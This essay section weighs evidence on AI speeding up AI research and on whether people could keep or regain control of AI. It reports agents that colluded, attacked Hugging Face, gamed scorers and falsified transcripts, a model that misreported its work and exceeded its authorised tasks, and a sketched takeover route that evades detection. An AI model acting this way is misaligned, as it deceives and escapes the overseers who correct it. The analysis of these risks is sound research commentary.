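Other estimates are more moderate. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) gave a software explosion about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

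### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

These twenty did not necessarily expect an explosion. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth, and a shortage of computing power came up in eleven. Many thought automation was dangerous mainly because it would bring every other risk closer. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

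Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between running experiments and having good ideas, and often thought ideas would be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones. One company researcher thought that once a model can reliably rank its own answers, human time becomes a less severe limit.

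Company researchers have seen more of the rapid progress firsthand. But people who believe in an explosion are more likely to join those companies, and investors reward confident claims. Academics have different pressures, and one interviewee said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The split is therefore weak evidence for either side, especially since Field and colleagues did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and the sample included only seven current company researchers and nine academics.

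### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI now does much of the work of AI research and development. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of this work its AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. It is harder to establish whether this makes progress faster.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant overall speed-up. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to edit about 88% of changes. They also chose research directions, designed experiments and diagnosed training problems. DeepMind's report drew partly on a survey of just 12 senior managers and specialists.

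Google DeepMind's index of Gemini's abilities, which combines 92 tests, rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only a few months of data, a real change of that size can easily fall short of significance, so the result doesn't rule out acceleration.

On 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk (*AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督*, 2026).

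The two accounts may be compatible. Google has released several models since the period the October figures cover, and AI can contribute a lot without greatly speeding up the whole process. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, also said in October that the company was "pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Because the October report includes measurements, it is better evidence than the chief executive's remark until Google publishes newer figures.

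Evidence from Anthropic suggests a larger effect. After four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, METR found that its recent progress was roughly twice as fast as before October 2025. This finding led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which put the company five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

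METR based its estimate partly on test scores for three unreleased models that are better than any public model. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded that extra computing power did not explain the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public version. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the evidence could help competitors speed up their own research. He agreed with many of the conclusions but said "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was helping, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR also depends on Anthropic for access. Still, METR's researchers do not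 seem to have been looking for this result, since Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected a substantial acceleration.

The Google and Anthropic results conflict less than they appear to. Google's 30% figure is statistically uncertain and falls at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The companies may also differ in how much they use AI, and they measured progress with different tests.

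Estimates of how much AI speeds up coding vary widely, even though coding is the best-studied part of the work. In August the AI Futures Project cited a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of 4 times. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Employees may overestimate the effect, since saving time on code doesn't help much if they then have to wait for an experiment.

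### A measurement that could decide

An explosion requires the growth rate to keep rising as the machines improve. A doubling in speed, even if AI caused all of it, could just mean that k in the equation is twice as large, and progress would then continue exponentially at the new pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. A single change of pace at one company isn't enough to show that it will.

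The most informative measurement would be the growth rate of software quality over several generations of models, after allowing for extra computing power. If AI did all the research and p were 1.39, a doubling that took 4.5 months would be followed by one of about 3.4 months and another of about 2.6. If p were 1, all three would take 4.5 months, and if p were below 1, each would take longer than the last. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is far too wide to show such differences, and the share of code written by AI wouldn't show them either.

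A company could also test for a bottleneck directly by giving a research team many more AI workers but no more chips for experiments, and seeing whether the team made faster progress. If progress barely sped up, computing power would be the limit, and millions of artificial researchers would add little. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their spending between human researchers, computing for experiments and computing for AI workers, which would help outsiders judge whether there is a bottleneck. Ord would also have companies report how long each round of improvement takes. METR saw no strong bottleneck at Anthropic, but the company redacted the part of the analysis that covered this.

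Even good measurements would have limits. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would look explosive, but the curve would never reach infinity if it continued that way. Progress might also accelerate for a year and then stall for lack of data, or slow down until someone removed a bottleneck. Ord told Robert Wiblin in July that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. He thinks local measurements can be evidence for or against an explosion but can't confirm it or rule it out.

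## Whether people could keep or regain control

Nearly everyone in this debate expects AI systems to go wrong sometimes, but they disagree about whether people will be able to notice and correct each failure or whether one could be impossible to undo. Vinge thought no confinement would hold a superhuman mind for long. Narayanan and Kapoor, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, think people can stay in control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

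### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a Forecasting Research Institute project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI spent April and May 2023 trying to find out why. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists from the institute's 2022 tournament. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. They debated online, and every two weeks each person had a call with an opponent in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

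A group concerned about AI risk and a group of sceptics estimated the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered extinction, or a collapse that for a million years keeps either the population below a million or world output below $1 trillion a year. A takeover that left most people alive would not count. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political reaction to GPT-4 rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

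Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, because each side could state the other's best arguments well. Sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that people would probably manage to control AI. The concerned participants replied that survival also requires many things to go right, and that companies have strong incentives to be careless. The two sides still disagreed widely when the question allowed for survivors. The concerned participants' median probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

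The organisers and participants proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change people's minds. The best one for bringing the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the outside world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. A yes would have raised the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%. But a typical pair from opposite sides started 22.7 percentage points apart, and learning the answer would narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points on average, mostly because the concerned person would lower their estimate slightly if the answer was no.

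A person's current probability estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, so someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently believe there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%.

The two groups also trusted different people. The concerned participants would have been much less worried if several well-known alignment researchers had halved their own estimates, and an agreed theoretical solution to alignment would have cut the group's median estimate to 2%. Neither would have changed the median sceptic's estimate. Sceptics cared more about whether other superforecasters changed their minds, whether someone developed a technology able to kill everyone, and whether an AI system swung an election on its own initiative.

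The groups were closer on longer-run questions. In this table, severe harm means extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant intellectual work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
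| Severe harm from AI, 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Severe harm from AI, 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Severe harm from AI at any time in those 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics also saw risks in AI, but they expected people to have centuries to find and correct mistakes, partly because they thought some important tasks would still need humans and that robots would lag behind. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI this century but not use it widely, compared with 4% for the concerned group. These figures are medians of eleven people chosen because they disagreed, so they don't show how divided experts are in general.

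Rosenberg and colleagues also noticed that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary online, one reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue from theory, since there is no precedent to cite. Another thought that an argument is probably not good enough if it doesn't persuade people with excellent forecasting records. Superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI progress, which weakens that objection.

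### Tools or agents

Experts may also disagree because sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI, about two-thirds of them academics. Their opinions fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool with no goals of its own, and thought people could always switch it off. Others expected advanced AI to become an agent with a drive to preserve itself.

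Overall, 35% of respondents agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) at least fairly well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this figure as the share who had heard of the term.

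Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement, but the evidence for this is thin. Participants who knew about instrumental convergence were more likely to reject the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about the subject. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people invited by email replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. Reading a short passage about AI risk barely changed participants' opinions. The sceptics in the 2023 project had far longer to learn the arguments and also barely changed their views, so while unfamiliarity may explain why some busy researchers dismiss the risk, it doesn't explain why people who have studied it still disagree.

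The distinction between tools and agents is more useful. Unlike a faulty tool, which stays faulty until someone fixes it, an agent pursuing a goal may find a way around the repair. How AI systems respond to correction is therefore good evidence of whether they are more like tools or agents. The incidents of 2026 provided some evidence of this kind.

### The failures of 2026

The July attack on Hugging Face began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, recounts in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Most were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their test. Some agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group, and a few refused to take part.

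OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows how slowly people responded when they lost control of AI agents. An agent left the first message on 12 May. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know what it meant. In early July the agents caused an outage, and staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the messages. Agents had a new message board running by 8 July. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. After OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, the company began stopping the tests, quarantined the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training.

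The off switch worked, but 68 days passed after the first message before anyone knew to use it. The earlier repair had failed almost immediately because staff treated the problem as an ordinary security fault.

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company's review of recent internal tests found that some unreleased models had exploited badly configured test environments, though none compromised an outside system, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

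OpenAI caught another problem before release and in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model misreported what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company planned to keep the same base model for later versions and to reward correct behaviour in further training.

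Tools that read a model's internal activity might eventually expose a model that behaves well only when someone is watching. Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December that the company already runs monitors based on such tools, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Precursors, corrected faults or careless engineering

One of the 2023 questions fits the July attack surprisingly well. It was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system of their own after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics' median probability of this happening by 2030 was 5%, and the concerned group's was 30%. OpenAI's quarantine of its model arguably counts. If it does, the median answers given in 2023 imply that the sceptics should now put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned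 group at 30%. Both estimates would be higher than before, and the gap between them would be wider in percentage points.

Pessimists see the attack as a precursor of something worse. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* that Nate Soares called it a "warning shot" and Yoshua Bengio a "wake-up call". Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, though there is no scale for measuring this. Cotra also described how a takeover could happen. Agents might establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. They would gain power as the company, and later governments, handed them more work.

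Each of those steps would give people a chance to notice. The July agents hardly tried to hide from people, but Cotra worries that later ones might. About 7% of the transcripts Cotra's team studied recorded a different command from the one the agent had run. The agents did this to deceive the automatic scorer, but it also corrupted the records that human investigators used. OpenAI had asked the outside investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so they couldn't rule out more successful tampering later.

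Part of this view is testable. Cotra expected leading agents to be able to set up such a hidden presence within six months, by about the end of February 2027. If outside testers gave them every opportunity and they still couldn't do it, that would count against the forecast. The pessimists' general view is harder to test, because they expect a capable deceiver to pass its tests. But researchers could plant bad goals in some models and see whether colleagues can reliably find them by reading the models' internal activity. If they could, and the same tools found nothing similar in ordinary models as these became more capable, pessimists would have a good reason to worry less.

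Optimists can point to faults that developers found and corrected. After the attack, OpenAI found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. It also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic built a system that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. It has also reported substantial progress against blackmail by its models in earlier experiments, although researchers in the same programme keep finding new kinds of misbehaviour, such as altering records.

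Some of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI already knew about the July attack when it improved its monitoring, so that attack was an easy test of the changes. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and agents that share their discoveries may need only one success. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating the problem as "mostly prosaic". The optimists' reading would be much harder to defend if agents escaped from a company that had all its new safeguards running, or if each correction led to the same fault in another form.

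OpenAI doesn't claim that the problem is solved. It too called the attack a "warning shot", and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. Correcting faults takes time, so the optimists' case depends partly on companies continuing to slow down when they find them.

Sceptics such as Heidy Khlaaf blame the engineering, and she argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic precautions would have prevented the attack. In her view, talk of the models' intentions lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while advertising how powerful the models are. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay and colleagues that the skills that let models attack computers also help people defend them.

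Khlaaf is right that OpenAI left out safeguards it already had. A stricter design would also have kept the test machines from reaching a service connected to the internet. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for. OpenAI had also tested the barrier, and the agents got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. The sceptics' explanation would fail if agents did the same thing from an environment with every ordinary precaution in place. METR's 44 incidents already make it hard to blame a single careless company, though several companies could have been careless in similar ways.

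The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet. The worm led to the first emergency response team for computer security, which began with four part-time workers. On this view, small accidents are valuable because they show people what to fix.

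The comparison is less comforting than it first appears. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who developed the theory of "normal accidents", thought that accidents were inevitable in complex systems and that society might have to redesign or abandon some technologies because of them. If accidents with AI are inevitable, people can learn from them only if the worst one is survivable. The Foundation also concedes that the response network built after the worm was not complete until about 2005, and that nobody will have that long with AI.

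### Getting control back

Researchers have spent far more effort on preventing a loss of control than on recovering from one. Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on what to do once a system is already operating outside human control. His framework covers containing the system, neutralising the threat, and preparing infrastructure and institutions to withstand the damage. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises that simulated a loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reported that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current and near-future models could do.

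Some procedures have improved since then. When OpenAI's monitors raise one of their most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause whatever the agents are doing. The company wants such shutdowns to eventually happen automatically.

OpenAI could end the July attack because it owned the computers on which the agents' models ran. Regaining control would be much harder if a model had copied itself to machines in several countries, which is why the question about METR mattered to both groups in 2023. Regaining control would also be harder if people depended on the system so much that they could not switch it off.

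A useful measure of control would be how long failures go undiscovered and who discovers them. In the OpenAI attack, the delay was about two months. A shorter delay as models became more capable would support the optimists, while a longer one, or outsiders continuing to notice failures first, would support the pessimists. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with access to the models and their training data. Such records would still omit failures that nobody had found.
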